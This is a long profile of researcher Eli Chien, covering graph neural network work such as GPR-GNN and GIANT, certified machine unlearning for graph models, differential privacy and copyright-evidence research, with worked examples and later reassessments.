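# Eli Chien: from graph learning at Illinois to provable machine unlearning

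## Career, collaborators and the problem of deleting data from a model

Eli Chien is an assistant professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University in Taipei. The early papers are under the name I Chien or I (Eli) Chien, and the name in Chinese is 簡翌. Chien mainly studies machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it, with less computation than training the model again without them. National Taiwan University's *Profile of I Chien* lists the field as "Regulatable (Trustworthy) AI", with research areas including privacy, unlearning, AI copyright and machine learning on graphs. Chien worked on graphs first, and finished a doctorate at the University of Illinois in November 2022. The abstract of the dissertation, *Learning on graphs* (2022), does not mention unlearning, although Chien and two co-authors had posted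 their first preprint on it that June.

### Education and posts

Chien took a B.S. in electrical engineering at National Taiwan University from 2012 to 2016 and worked there with I-Hsiang Wang on finding communities in hypergraphs. A graph links items in pairs, while a hypergraph can link three or more at once, as a scientific paper links all its authors. Chien, Wang and Chung-Yi Lin studied the minimum number of these links an observer must see to recover the hidden groups, and which efficient algorithms reach that limit. Their first paper came out in 2017, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists two more, from 2018 and 2019.

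Chien began a doctorate at Illinois in 2017 under Olgica Milenkovic. In the summer of 2019, Chien worked at Nokia Bell Labs with Antonia Tulino and Jaime Llorca on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which labels to ask for. Chien spent the summers of 2021 and 2022 at Amazon Search. The work there led to a way to turn raw text into numerical features using a graph, and a way to improve classifiers that choose among a very large number of labels. Amazon gave Chien a fellowship after the summer of 2021, according to Chien's *full news log*.

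Chien moved to Georgia Tech in August 2023 as a postdoctoral fellow with Pan Li, and to Google in June 2025 as a visiting researcher hosted by Peter Kairouz. Kairouz also co-wrote *MAPLE* (Chien, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the holder of sensitive documents, such as a clinic, can get a language model to write artificial documents that resemble them, with a mathematical limit on what the new documents reveal about any one original.

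Taiwan's Ministry of Education made Chien a Yushan Young Fellow in September 2025, and the post at National Taiwan University began in February 2026. By then unlearning had become the subject of nearly all Chien's invited talks. The list of *professional activities* includes talks on it at Google in April 2024, the Advanced AI Safety Forum in Taiwan in December 2025 and NVIDIA in January 2026. In May 2026 the machine learning conference ICML accepted two more papers Chien co-authored, one on the privacy of a training method that doesn't use gradients and one on bypassing the safeguards of commercial language models.

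### Collaborators

Milenkovic is Chien's longest-standing current co-author. Their first joint paper, from 2018, was on clustering data with the help of queries. Milenkovic then advised Chien's dissertation and co-wrote both papers on unlearning in graph models, as well as a 2025 study of whether language models forget.

Pan Li, too, began working with Chien well before Georgia Tech. They posted a preprint on hypergraphs in November 2018, and in 2019 they shared first authorship of a paper on generalized PageRank, a family of methods for spreading information along the links of a graph. Li sat on Chien's dissertation committee in 2022 and became Chien's postdoctoral host the next year. The theory of unlearning by noisy training dates from the postdoc. Chien is first author and Li last author of the papers on it, and Haoyu Wang and Ziang Chen are coauthors of two.

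Chien marks equal contributors with an asterisk in the list of publications. Jianhao Peng was an equal contributor on GPR-GNN, a 2021 graph neural network that is among Chien's best-known works, and on a 2022 model for hypergraphs. Chao Pan was also one on the hypergraph model and on both 2023 graph unlearning papers, so the first guarantees for deleting data from graph models are as much Pan's work as Chien's. Wei-Ning Chen was an equal contributor on a 2023 paper about training graph models under differential privacy, and co-authored the 2025 paper on training without gradients.

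Rongzhe Wei collaborated with Chien during Chien's years at Georgia Tech. Wei led a 2024 paper on private PageRank and then two studies of unlearning in language models. The first of these studies appeared at ICML 2025 and lists Chien last, the usual position for the senior author. Chien reports having been the project's main adviser.

### Why deleting the record is not enough

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, under a "right to be forgotten". In a talk abstract for Georgia Tech's *School of CSE Seminar Series* (2025), Chien reads this right broadly, saying that on request the data holder should erase the data "and the corresponding derivatives", which would include a trained model. This is a computer scientist's paraphrase. The regulation attaches conditions and exceptions to erasure, and courts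 and regulators have to decide how far the duty reaches into a model. Such laws did prompt the research, and *Efficient Model Updates for Approximate Unlearning of Graph-Structured Data*, by Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, opens with them as the reason unlearning matters.

A very small model shows the difficulty. Suppose ten people report their salaries to a company, and the model is their average, 52,000 dollars. One of them, who earns 70,000, asks the company to erase the figure. The company deletes the row, but the average it already computed is still 52,000, when it would have been 50,000 without that person's salary. Anyone who knows that the other nine earn 450,000 in total can work out the deleted salary from the old average.

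Removing one salary from an average of ten only requires multiplying the average by ten, subtracting the salary and dividing by nine. A neural network has no such formula. Training passes over the data many times, and each record changes many parameters, which then affect how the next record changes them. No separate part of the model holds one person's data, but traces of individuals remain. Large language models memorize some of their training text, which is the risk Chien and colleagues start from in *MAPLE*. A membership inference attack can sometimes identify whether a given record was in the training data, without recovering its content.

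Retraining a model from scratch without the deleted data removes that data's influence completely, so researchers use it as the standard for judging unlearning. But a company would have to repeat the entire training run each time one person out of millions left. In the Georgia Tech abstract, Chien calls this "prohibitively costly" and defines the goal of unlearning as an efficient approximation to retraining.

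### Certified removal and differential privacy

Anyone who offers an approximation has to say how good it is. Comparing the parameters of two models one by one will not do, because training usually involves chance, in the starting values and in the order of the data, and even two honest retrainings end with different parameters. Certified removal compares probabilities instead. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset and $D'$ the dataset without the deleted record. Let $U$ be the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model and may also look at the data. The removal counts as certified, within limits $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every set $S$ of possible models

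$$P[U(A(D)) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

and if the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In words: pick any property that a finished model might have. The unlearned model may have it at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often as a retrained model would, plus $\delta$, and the retrained model may not outdo the unlearned one by more than that either.

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7. If 10% of retrained models would have the property, then at most about 27% of unlearned models may have it, plus $\delta$, and at least about 3.7%, less a correction for $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the upper limit drops to 11%. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the factor is 148, which puts the upper limit above 100%, so it is no constraint. The $\delta$ term allows for rare failures. Researchers commonly set it to one divided by the number of records,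 as Chien and colleagues do in *MAPLE*.

The same numbers also limit how well an attacker can detect traces of a deleted record. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a test that raises a false alarm on 1% of retrained models will flag at most 2.7% of unlearned models, plus $\delta$. This limit holds for every possible test, including those not yet invented, which is the main advantage of a proof over an experiment.

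Differential privacy (DP) rests on almost the same inequality, without the unlearning step:

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets that differ by one record. It is a promise about training itself: the outcome hardly depends on any one person's data. Here $\varepsilon$ goes by the name of privacy loss, and a smaller value means a stricter guarantee.

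DP is sufficient for unlearning because, if training already satisfies the second inequality, the first holds even when $U$ does nothing. The company can delete the row and keep the model. This works best when only one person leaves, since the guarantee weakens as more do. With five deletions at $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor grows from 2.7 to $e^5$, which is 148 again.

Unlearning does not require DP, however. A company can train a model without any privacy protection and retrain it from scratch after each deletion request. This removes the data perfectly, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, but leaves everyone still in the dataset exposed. In the salary example, if salaries can be as high as a million dollars, one person can shift an average of ten by as much as 100,000 dollars. DP at $\varepsilon = 1$ therefore requires random noise of about that size, which swamps an average of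 50,000. Subtracting one known salary requires no noise, because unlearning deals with a single named record after the request arrives, while DP has to protect everyone before anyone knows who will ask to leave.

Much of Chien's later theory falls between these two extremes. As Chien describes it, a developer first trains with only a little noise and accepts a privacy loss above the target. When a deletion request comes in, the developer brings the loss down to the target with further noisy training.

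### Copyright and the checking of privacy proofs

Copyright cases also raise the question of whether a model carries traces of a particular work, and Chien has applied the same mathematics to them. *GenAI Copyright Evidence with Operational Meaning*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chien, Amit Saha of Georgia Tech and colleagues, dealt with whether a model's outputs infringe. The longer version, *The Access–Similarity Lens*, which Saha leads with Huang and colleagues, addresses whether the model itself is a copy. It turns each of two conditions from American case law into a game between plaintiff and defendant.

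The first condition is access, meaning that the developer trained the model on the work. The defendant flips a coin to decide whether to include in the training data the material that shares protected expression with the plaintiff's work. The plaintiff sees the model, the work and the rest of the training data, and guesses whether that material was included. An accusation is credible if the plaintiff's method often detects real use and rarely flags a model trained without the material. The second condition is similarity. The plaintiff starts with partial knowledge of the work, such as a caption, and tries to use the model to reconstruct the work to within a set distance of the original.

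Saha and colleagues proved that DP training limits the plaintiff in both games. In the access game, the rate of correct detection cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the rate of false accusation, plus $\delta$. They then fine-tuned a language model, Llama2-7B, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion, and attacked both. DP made the attacks much less successful, while filtering the models' output without changing their parameters barely helped. DP also reduced quality somewhat. For pictures of Pokémon, one automatic quality score fell from 0.812 to 0.729 at $\varepsilon = 5$.

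The theorem does not explain the access result, though. The strictest setting in the experiments was $\varepsilon = 5$. At that setting and a false accusation rate of 1%, the formula gives a maximum detection rate of 148%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The protection worked against the attacks that Saha and colleagues tried, but the evidence for it at these settings is experimental, and a better attack could overturn the finding.

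Even specialists can easily make mistakes in this kind of reasoning. *DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, including Chien, 2026) tests whether language models can catch them. Each of its 713 questions describes an algorithm and asks whether it satisfies a stated privacy guarantee. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort correctly answered 99.5% of the 588 textbook questions and 82% of the 125 questions drawn from research papers. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, reached 88% on the research questions. Answering "no" to all of those would have scored 66%, because 83 of the 125 claims are false. These scores date from early 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

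One question that GPT-5.5 got wrong concerns a dataset split into parts, with a separate private computation on each. If no two parts share a record, the privacy losses do not accumulate, because each person's data is used in only one computation. Wang and colleagues changed the condition to require only that consecutive parts share no records. The first and third parts may then overlap, so one person's data may be used in both computations, and the guarantee fails. GPT-5.5 accepted the altered version as correct in all five attempts.

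## Learning from graphs at Illinois

Chien's doctoral work centred on predicting the labels of a graph's nodes from their features and links. In Cora, a standard test set, the nodes are scientific papers, the links are citations, the features record which words a paper contains, and the label is its field. The words alone are a good guide to the field, and the links help further because papers mostly cite others in the same field. The design of a method must determine how far along the links to gather information and how much weight to give it.

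### Inverse PageRank

Chien's first answer built on PageRank, the algorithm that Larry Page and colleagues devised to rank web pages. In PageRank, a walker starts at one node and keeps following links at random. The landing probability $x_v^{(k)}$ is the chance that the walker is on node $v$ after $k$ steps. A generalized PageRank (GPR) score is a weighted sum of these chances over walks of every length, $\sum_k \gamma_k x_v^{(k)}$, and each choice of the GPR weights $\gamma_k$ gives a different method. The best-known method, personalized PageRank, uses weights that shrink by a constant factor at every step, so nearby nodes count most.

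Li, Chien and Milenkovic (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized PageRank Methods for Seed-Expansion Community Detection*, looked for the weights that best recover a community from a few known members. Earlier theory compared the average landing probabilities of a random walk inside and outside the community. The gap between these averages shrinks by a constant factor per step, which on its own would seem to justify giving later steps less weight. Li and colleagues found that the scatter of individual probabilities around the averages shrinks at almost the same rate, so a long walk gives a weak signal but also very little noise.

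Suppose the gap and the scatter both halve at each step. Both are 0.5 after one step and 0.125 after three, so the third step separates members from outsiders as well as the first. Weights that also halve would give the third step a sixteenth of the first step's influence. Li and colleagues instead derived weights by dividing the gap by the square of the scatter, which gives 2, 4 and 8, so every step counts equally. They called the method Inverse PageRank. Its simplest form weights step $k$ by $\theta^{-k}$, and they used $\theta$ between 0.90 and 0.99 in their tests on real networks.

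The derivation ignores correlations between steps, and the proofs apply only to graphs with fairly many links per node. On synthetic graphs with two communities of 500 nodes, Inverse PageRank clearly beat personalized PageRank and came close to belief propagation, which is statistically optimal for such graphs. It also beat personalized PageRank on Cora and two other citation networks. The advantage nearly vanished where communities overlap. In the DBLP network of co-authors, Inverse PageRank recovered 29.3% of a community after 20 steps, compared with 29.1% for personalized PageRank.

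### GPR-GNN

Li and colleagues noted that graph neural networks (GNNs) usually had only two or three layers, so they could not use the long walks that had proved informative. In *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network* (2020), Chien, Peng and colleagues proposed a GNN that could use long walks and that learned the GPR weights from the labelled nodes instead of deriving them in advance. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021.

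GPR-GNN begins with an ordinary neural network, which turns each node's features into a hidden vector without looking at the links. Stacked together, these vectors form the table $H^{(0)}$. The model then carries out $K$ propagation steps, $H^{(k)} = \tilde{A} H^{(k-1)}$, in which every node mixes its vector with those of its neighbours. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ records the links, including one from each node to itself, and scales each link down according to how many links its two ends have. Finally the model adds up all $K+1$ tables:

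$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k H^{(k)}.$$

A node's predicted class is the one with the largest entry in its row of $Z$. Training adjusts the weights $\gamma_k$ together with the neural network, and they may become negative. The experiments use $K = 10$, so these weights add only eleven parameters to the model.

The design addresses two faults of earlier GNNs. The first is that most of them average each node with its neighbours, which helps on homophilic graphs, where linked nodes mostly share a label, but not on heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes mostly have different labels. In a dating network, for example, most links join people of different genders, so averaging makes the genders harder to tell apart. The second fault is over-smoothing. After many rounds of averaging, a node's vector depends only on how many links the node has, and the model predicts the same class for every node.

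A graph of six nodes shows what negative weights can do. Put the nodes in two groups of three, and link each node to all three in the other group. Give one group the value 1 and the other −1. A propagation step replaces each value by the average of the node's own and its neighbours', which for the first group is $(1-1-1-1)/4 = -0.5$. So each step multiplies the difference between the groups by −0.5, while a value that all six nodes share stays as it is, multiplied by 1. These multipliers are eigenvalues of $\tilde{A}$. For a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the whole weighted sum multiplies it by

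$$g(\lambda) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \lambda^k.$$

With $K = 2$ and the fixed positive weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, $g(1) = 1$ but $g(-0.5) = 0.5 - 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375$, so the sum shrinks the difference between the groups by more than half. With the weights 1, −0.5 and 0.25, $g(1) = 0.75$ and $g(-0.5) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.3125$, so the difference grows. Classification depends on the size of this difference relative to the noise, meaning chance differences between members of the same group, which have eigenvalue 0.25 in this graph. The positive weights multiply the noise by 0.58 and the difference between the groups by only 0.44, while the signed weights multiply the noise by 0.89 and the difference between the groups by 1.31.

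Chien and colleagues proved a general version. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, with at least one positive weight after step 0, the sum shrinks every other pattern relative to the smoothest one, which makes it a low-pass filter. Weights of the form $(-\alpha)^k$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, shrink the smoothest pattern relative to the others when $K$ is large. The low-pass result covers APPNP, a 2018 model with fixed personalized PageRank weights, and SGC, a 2019 model that uses only the last propagation step. The theorem compares each pattern only with the smoothest, so it does not by itself predict a model's accuracy.

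Their other theorem concerns over-smoothing. Suppose the late, over-smoothed steps dominate $Z$, so that all nodes receive the same class. If the training set contains at least one node of each class, some of those predictions are wrong, and shrinking the weights on the late steps reduces the error. Ordinary training therefore pushes those weights towards zero until the late steps no longer dominate. The proof assumes many propagation steps and a final stage that assigns nearly all the probability to the top class. APPNP also avoids over-smoothing, but its weights don't depend on the labels.

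### Tests on synthetic and real graphs

Chien and colleagues generated graphs from the contextual stochastic block model, which let them vary homophily while keeping the total information fixed. Each graph had 5,000 nodes in two equal classes, with 2,000 features per node. A parameter $\phi$ ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, only the features carry information. At either extreme, only the links do, and they mostly join nodes of different classes at −1 and nodes of the same class at 1. They ran each experiment 100 times, with either 2.5% or 60% of the nodes used for training.

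GPR-GNN beat every other model whenever $\phi$ was negative. The weights it learned from a random start also matched the theory, rising with $k$ on strongly homophilic graphs, as in Inverse PageRank, and alternating in sign on heterophilic ones. To test whether GPR-GNN could escape over-smoothing, Chien and colleagues put all the initial weight on the tenth step at $\phi = -1$. Before training, 96 of 100 runs gave every node the same class. Training raised average accuracy from 50.07% to 98.79%.

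They obtained the following accuracies, in per cent, on real graphs. GCN is the standard graph convolutional network, and "features only" is a neural network that ignores the links. The models trained on 2.5% of the nodes in Cora and PubMed and 60% of the nodes in the other graphs.

| Graph | Average share of neighbours with the same label | Features only | GCN | APPNP | GPR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
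| Cora | 0.83 | 50.3 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| PubMed | 0.79 | 80.6 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Chameleon | 0.25 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 51.9 | 67.5 |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 34.8 | 49.9 |
| Actor | 0.22 | 38.6 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| Cornell | 0.30 | 91.4 | 66.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Texas | 0.06 | 92.3 | 75.2 | 91.2 | 92.9 |

On Texas, GPR-GNN was nearly 18 points ahead of GCN but less than a point ahead of the network that ignores the links, and those two models' confidence intervals overlap. The results on Cornell and Actor are similar. On these graphs, GPR-GNN mainly avoided the harm that averaging does, which is useful but doesn't show that it can learn from heterophilic links. The evidence for that comes from Chameleon and Squirrel, where using the links added about 21 and 19 points. Even there, the low-pass theorem is only part of the explanation, since SGC, which the theorem also covers,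 reached 63.0% on Chameleon.

### Later assessments

Chameleon and Squirrel turned out to be faulty. Their nodes are Wikipedia articles, labelled by band of monthly traffic. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, found that more than half the nodes in each were duplicates, with the same traffic and outgoing links as another node. One group in Squirrel had 48 copies. Because copies appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by matching neighbourhoods from the training data. Texas is flawed because it has only 183 nodes, and one of its five classes has a single member.

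When Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates, GPR-GNN rose from 13th to 3rd of 17 models on Squirrel and from 14th to 6th on Chameleon, so in their runs it had depended on them less than most of the other models. But it now beat a features-only network by just 2.4 points on Squirrel and 3.2 on Chameleon, about as much as its own results varied between data splits.

GPR-GNN did worse on the five new graphs that Platonov and colleagues built. In one of them, roman-empire, the nodes are the words of a long Wikipedia article and the labels are their grammatical roles. GPR-GNN labeled 64.9% of the words correctly, compared with 65.9% for the features-only network and 85.7% for GraphSAGE, a standard GNN from 2017. GPR-GNN clearly beat the features-only network only on minesweeper, a grid based on the computer game. It tied on one graph and fell behind on the other three, by 15 points on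 a graph of users of a question-and-answer site. Signed weights can't be the whole reason, because GPR-GNN is a features-only network when all the weight is on step 0. Platonov and colleagues had also strengthened the standard GNNs with extra layers and skip connections, which may explain part of their lead.

Luan, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared 11 specialised models on 27 datasets in *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*. GPR-GNN's average rank was 7.1 (lower is better), against 5.9 for the best of four simple baselines on each dataset. This comparison is unfair to GPR-GNN because its scores for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are identical to those in the original paper, which come from training on 2.5% of the nodes, while Luan and colleagues describe training on 60%. On the 21 heterophilic datasets alone, GPR-GNN and the best baseline both average a rank of about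 5.9. On the ten graphs where links hurt the standard models, GPR-GNN averaged 5.3 and the best baseline 6.1.

Researchers still use GPR-GNN for comparison. *Full-Spectrum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes it among five representative models of its type. In *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026), Choi, Kil and colleagues retuned it on the older graphs. It scored 83.5% on Texas, close to their new model's 84.3%, and 51.5% on the original Squirrel, below the 55.0% of a well-tuned GCN. For roman-empire, Choi and colleagues reused GPR-GNN's 2023 score of 64.9%, and their model scored 90.1%.

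The idea of learning the weights has held up better than the model's ranking. A theoretical analysis, *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)* (2025), found that GPR-GNN handles heterophilic graphs better than PPNP, a close relative of APPNP with fixed weights, and generally has a lower expected error. The weights can still be improved. In *Enhancing Spectral Graph Neural Networks with LLM-Predicted Homophily* (2025), using a language model's estimate of homophily raised GPR-GNN's accuracy by 1.17% on average over nine datasets, the smallest gain among the four models tested.

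### GIANT and the dissertation

GPR-GNN needs numerical features, but the raw data are often text. The usual practice was to convert each text to numbers without using the graph. *Node Feature Extraction by Self-Supervised Multi-scale Neighborhood Prediction* (Chien, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021), from Chien's internship at Amazon, introduced GIANT, a method that also uses the graph's links in this conversion. GIANT trains BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, to predict from a node's text which other nodes it links to. The GNN then uses BERT's vectors as its features.

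A graph with a hundred million nodes has a hundred million possible answers, so GIANT sorts the nodes into a tree of clusters, and BERT learns to predict broad clusters before narrower ones. To build the tree, GIANT represents each node by the combined text features of its neighbours, which amounts to one propagation step. Chien and colleagues proved that, on graphs from the contextual stochastic block model, combining features this way separates the two classes more and more sharply as the graph grows, while the raw features do not.

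A more common training task is link prediction, in which the model predicts a link between two nodes if their texts are similar. This assumes homophily, but in the graph of six nodes above, members of the same group may have identical texts and never link to each other. GIANT assumes only that nodes with similar texts have similar neighbours, which is also true in that graph.

On ogbn-papers100M, a citation network of 111 million papers, GIANT's features raised the accuracy of a neural network that ignores the links from 47.2% to 61.1%, and that of the leading GNN of the time from 68.3% to 69.7%. On the smaller ogbn-arxiv, GraphSAGE scored 71.0% with features from a BERT that had not been trained on the graph, 66.6% when BERT was trained on link prediction, and 74.6% with GIANT. Platonov and colleagues class both networks as highly homophilic, so these tests don't support the argument that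 GIANT has an advantage on heterophilic graphs.

Chien's 2022 dissertation, *Learning on graphs: from theory to practice*, consists of Inverse PageRank, GPR-GNN and GIANT, in that order. Chien presents them as a series of methods for labelling nodes, linked by the idea of propagation. Several of Chien's other papers from those years are not part of it, including work on classifiers for hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits tree-like data, and on a method for estimating the number of SARS-CoV-2 mutations from small samples.

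## Deleting a node, an edge or a feature with a guarantee

Chien's first work on unlearning was *Certified Graph Unlearning*, written with Pan and Milenkovic. It appeared online in June 2022 and at a NeurIPS workshop later that year. ICLR published a later version in 2023 as *Efficient Model Updates for Approximate Unlearning of Graph-Structured Data*.

Privacy laws prompted the work, but Chien and colleagues warned in an appendix that the right to be forgotten could significantly set back life-saving discoveries in medicine and biology, which depend on many diverse samples. They wrote that a compromise was needed. Chien's earlier research also shaped the work, since the paper's models are SGC and a linear form of GPR-GNN, both of which Chien had studied in 2020. That research may have prompted the choice of subject too, but this is an inference.

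The only previous method for graphs that Chien and colleagues knew of was GraphEraser, from *Graph Unlearning* (2022) by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. It splits the graph into parts and trains a separate model on each. After a deletion request, it retrains only the models whose parts have changed. It chooses the parts by looking for communities. Drawing on the earlier research, Chien and colleagues objected that this assumes a homophilic graph.

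### How links spread a person's data

In an ordinary table, each person's record is one row, and deleting it leaves the other rows as they were. A graph model trains on the features produced by the propagation steps, which mix the values of linked nodes. For example, if three nodes are all linked to one another and have the values 6, 3 and 0, one propagation step gives each node the average, 3. If the first person asks for deletion, the 6 becomes 0 and each average falls to 1. All three rows of the training data change, although only one person made a request. With enough steps, one deletion can change every row in a connected graph.

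Chien and colleagues distinguished three kinds of request. Feature removal erases a node's features and label but keeps its links, as when a social network user clears a profile. Edge removal erases one link and keeps all features and labels, as when a user cuts the connection to one friend. Node removal, the hardest to analyse, erases the features, the label and every link, as when a user closes an account.

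### The removal procedure

The procedure extends one that Chuan Guo and colleagues published in 2020 for data without links. It applies to a model with a single layer of weights $w$, trained by minimising a loss $L(w, D)$. The loss is the sum of the errors on the training nodes and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. It is convex, or bowl-shaped, with one lowest point, so retraining always gives the same weights.

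At the lowest point the gradient, or slope, of the loss is zero. Deleting data changes the shape of the bowl, which leaves the old weights $w^\star$ on a slope. When a request arrives, the developer updates the graph, repeats the propagation steps and computes how much the gradient at $w^\star$ has changed:

$$\Delta = \nabla L(w^\star, D) - \nabla L(w^\star, D').$$

In Guo's method, $\Delta$ is the sum of the deleted record's share of the gradient and its share of the penalty. Chien and colleagues added a third term, which sums the change in gradient over all the other training nodes, because the deletion changes their mixed features too. This term is zero when the graph has no edges.

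The developer then moves the weights by one Newton step,

$$w^- = w^\star + H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the new loss. A Newton step treats the loss as a parabola and jumps to where the lowest point would then be. The salary example from the first section shows it at work, because an average is the number that minimises half the sum of squared distances to the data. For the nine people who remain, the gradient at the old average is $9 \times 52{,}000 - 450{,}000 = 18{,}000$, so $\Delta = -18{,}000$. The curvature is 9. The step is therefore −2,000, and the new value is 50,000, exactly what retraining would give. Chien and colleagues noted that the same holds for any model with a squared-error loss, so unlearning is then perfect and needs no noise.

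Classifiers usually have a logistic loss, which is not a parabola, and the step lands near the lowest point but not on it. The gradient $r$ that remains there carries some trace of the deleted data. To hide it, the developer prepares in advance. During the original training, the developer adds a random term $b \cdot w$ to the loss, where each entry of $b$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\alpha$. This tilts the bowl a little in a random direction. An unlearned model with leftover gradient $r$ is exactly the model that retraining would have produced with the tilt $b - r$ instead of $b$. If $r$ is small enough compared with $\alpha$, an observer can barely distinguish the two cases. Removal is certified, within limits $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, as long as the size of $r$ stays within a budget of

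$$\frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the budget is about 0.023. Each request leaves some gradient behind, so the developer keeps a running total of upper bounds on it. When the total exceeds the budget, the developer retrains from scratch with fresh noise and resets the total to zero.

### How large the bounds are

The preprint's main theorems limit the leftover gradient in the worst case. For feature removal, the limit is

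$$\|r\| \le \frac{\gamma_2\,\bigl(2c\lambda + (c\gamma_1 + \lambda c_1)\,d\bigr)^2}{\lambda^4 (m-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of training nodes and $d$ is the node's degree, counting its link to itself. The other constants describe the loss. For the logistic loss, $c = c_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1/4$.

Suppose a node has four neighbours, so that $d = 5$, and let $\lambda = 0.01$ and $m = 1{,}001$. The bracket is $0.02 + 0.26 \times 5 = 1.32$. Its square, divided by 4, is 0.4356, and dividing by $\lambda^4 \times 1{,}000 = 0.00001$ gives 43,560. The corresponding theorems for the other requests give these values with two propagation steps:

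| Request | What makes the bound grow | Bound in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removal | The node's degree | 43,560 |
| Edge removal | The number of propagation steps | about 108,000 |
| Node removal | Both | about 552,000 |

The degree matters because a node with many links is part of many other nodes' mixtures. A node's total weight in all the mixed features is at most $d$, however many steps the model takes. That limit is loose, but influence does grow with degree. In a connected graph, the total settles after many steps at the node's degree divided by the average degree, so a hub with ten times the average number of links has ten times the average influence. The bound squares this influence. With 100 neighbours instead of four, the 43,560 becomes about 17 million.

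The bound for removing an edge does not depend on the degree of either node the edge connects. A node with many edges affects many other nodes, but each edge contributes only a small part of that node's own average, so the two effects cancel.

All these values are far above the budget of 0.023. For feature removal the ratio is nearly two million. To close the gap in this example, a developer would need about 1.9 billion training nodes, or a penalty 88 times as strong, which would leave the model little freedom to fit the data. In practice the worst-case theorems explain what makes a deletion expensive, and the method relies on a different bound, which the developer computes from the data at each request:

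$$\|r\| \le \gamma_2\,\|Z'\|\,\|H^{-1}\Delta\|\,\|Z'H^{-1}\Delta\|.$$

Here $Z'$ is the table of mixed features after the deletion. The formula uses the length of the step the model took, whereas the theorems assume the longest possible step. Chien and colleagues found that this gives tighter bounds. They also removed each training node in turn, and removing nodes with more links did leave a larger gradient. A developer who never wants to retrain must rely on the worst-case bounds, and they advised against allowing the removal of nodes with many links in that case.

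### Experiments

Chien and colleagues tested the method on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and two Amazon networks, Computers and Photo, which link products that customers buy together. By default, the model took two propagation steps and the guarantee was $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$. They compared the method with retraining after every request and with Guo's method, which ignores the links.

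In the preprint, Chien and colleagues report that removing 20% of the nodes in Cora lowered accuracy by only 0.1% and took a quarter as long as retraining after each request. In the ICLR abstract, they give the same results for removing 200 of 1,208 training nodes, which is about 17%. Accuracy was 12% higher than with methods that ignore the links, for a similar running time. Most of that advantage probably comes from the links, which make papers in Cora much easier to classify whether or not data is deleted. Guo's method was also often slower, because it used up its budget sooner and had to retrain more often.

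The small loss of accuracy shows that the model remains useful, but the evidence that Chien's method forgets is the proof, because accuracy is a poor test of forgetting. In *Is Graph Unlearning Ready for Practice?*, Jain, Kalvani and colleagues (2026) retrained a standard GCN on Cora without 10% of the nodes, and its accuracy went from 89% to 88%, so a company that ignored the deletion requests would also have reported good accuracy.

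The fourfold speed-up saves little time per request because retraining on these graphs is already fast. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, retraining a GCN took 0.65 seconds on Cora and 9.9 seconds on ogbn-arxiv. The saving matters if many requests arrive one at a time, which is the case Chien and colleagues had in mind.

They also compared their method with GNNs trained under differential privacy, which would need no update after a deletion. Published models of this kind needed $\varepsilon$ of at least 5 for reasonable accuracy, even when protecting only one node or link, while the unlearning method stayed close to the accuracy of retraining at $\varepsilon = 1$. The figures come from different datasets because the code for the private models was not public.

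### Classifying whole graphs

The same three researchers then studied models that assign a label to an entire graph. *Unlearning Graph Classifiers with Limited Data Resources* (Pan, Chien and Milenkovic, 2022), which appeared at the ACM Web Conference in 2023, addresses the case where only a few labelled graphs are available, so deleting data can seriously damage the model. Their method uses the graph scattering transform, a fixed mathematical formula that turns a graph into numerical features. The transform isn't trained, so it retains no information about the training data, and only the classifier that uses its output has to unlearn. Chien and colleagues had suggested this combination in the appendix of their first preprint.

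In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, this method ran out of memory on all six graphs in the main comparison. But they tested it on labelling the nodes of single graphs, and Pan and colleagues had built it to classify whole graphs.

### Larger graphs and other models

The method repeats all the propagation steps for every request, and on a large graph this takes up nearly all the running time. Yi and Wei (2024), in *Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning*, measured this on ogbn-papers100M, which has 1.6 billion links. After they removed 5,000 links, repeating the propagation took 1.89 hours. Retraining took 1.91 hours including propagation, so skipping the training saved almost no time.

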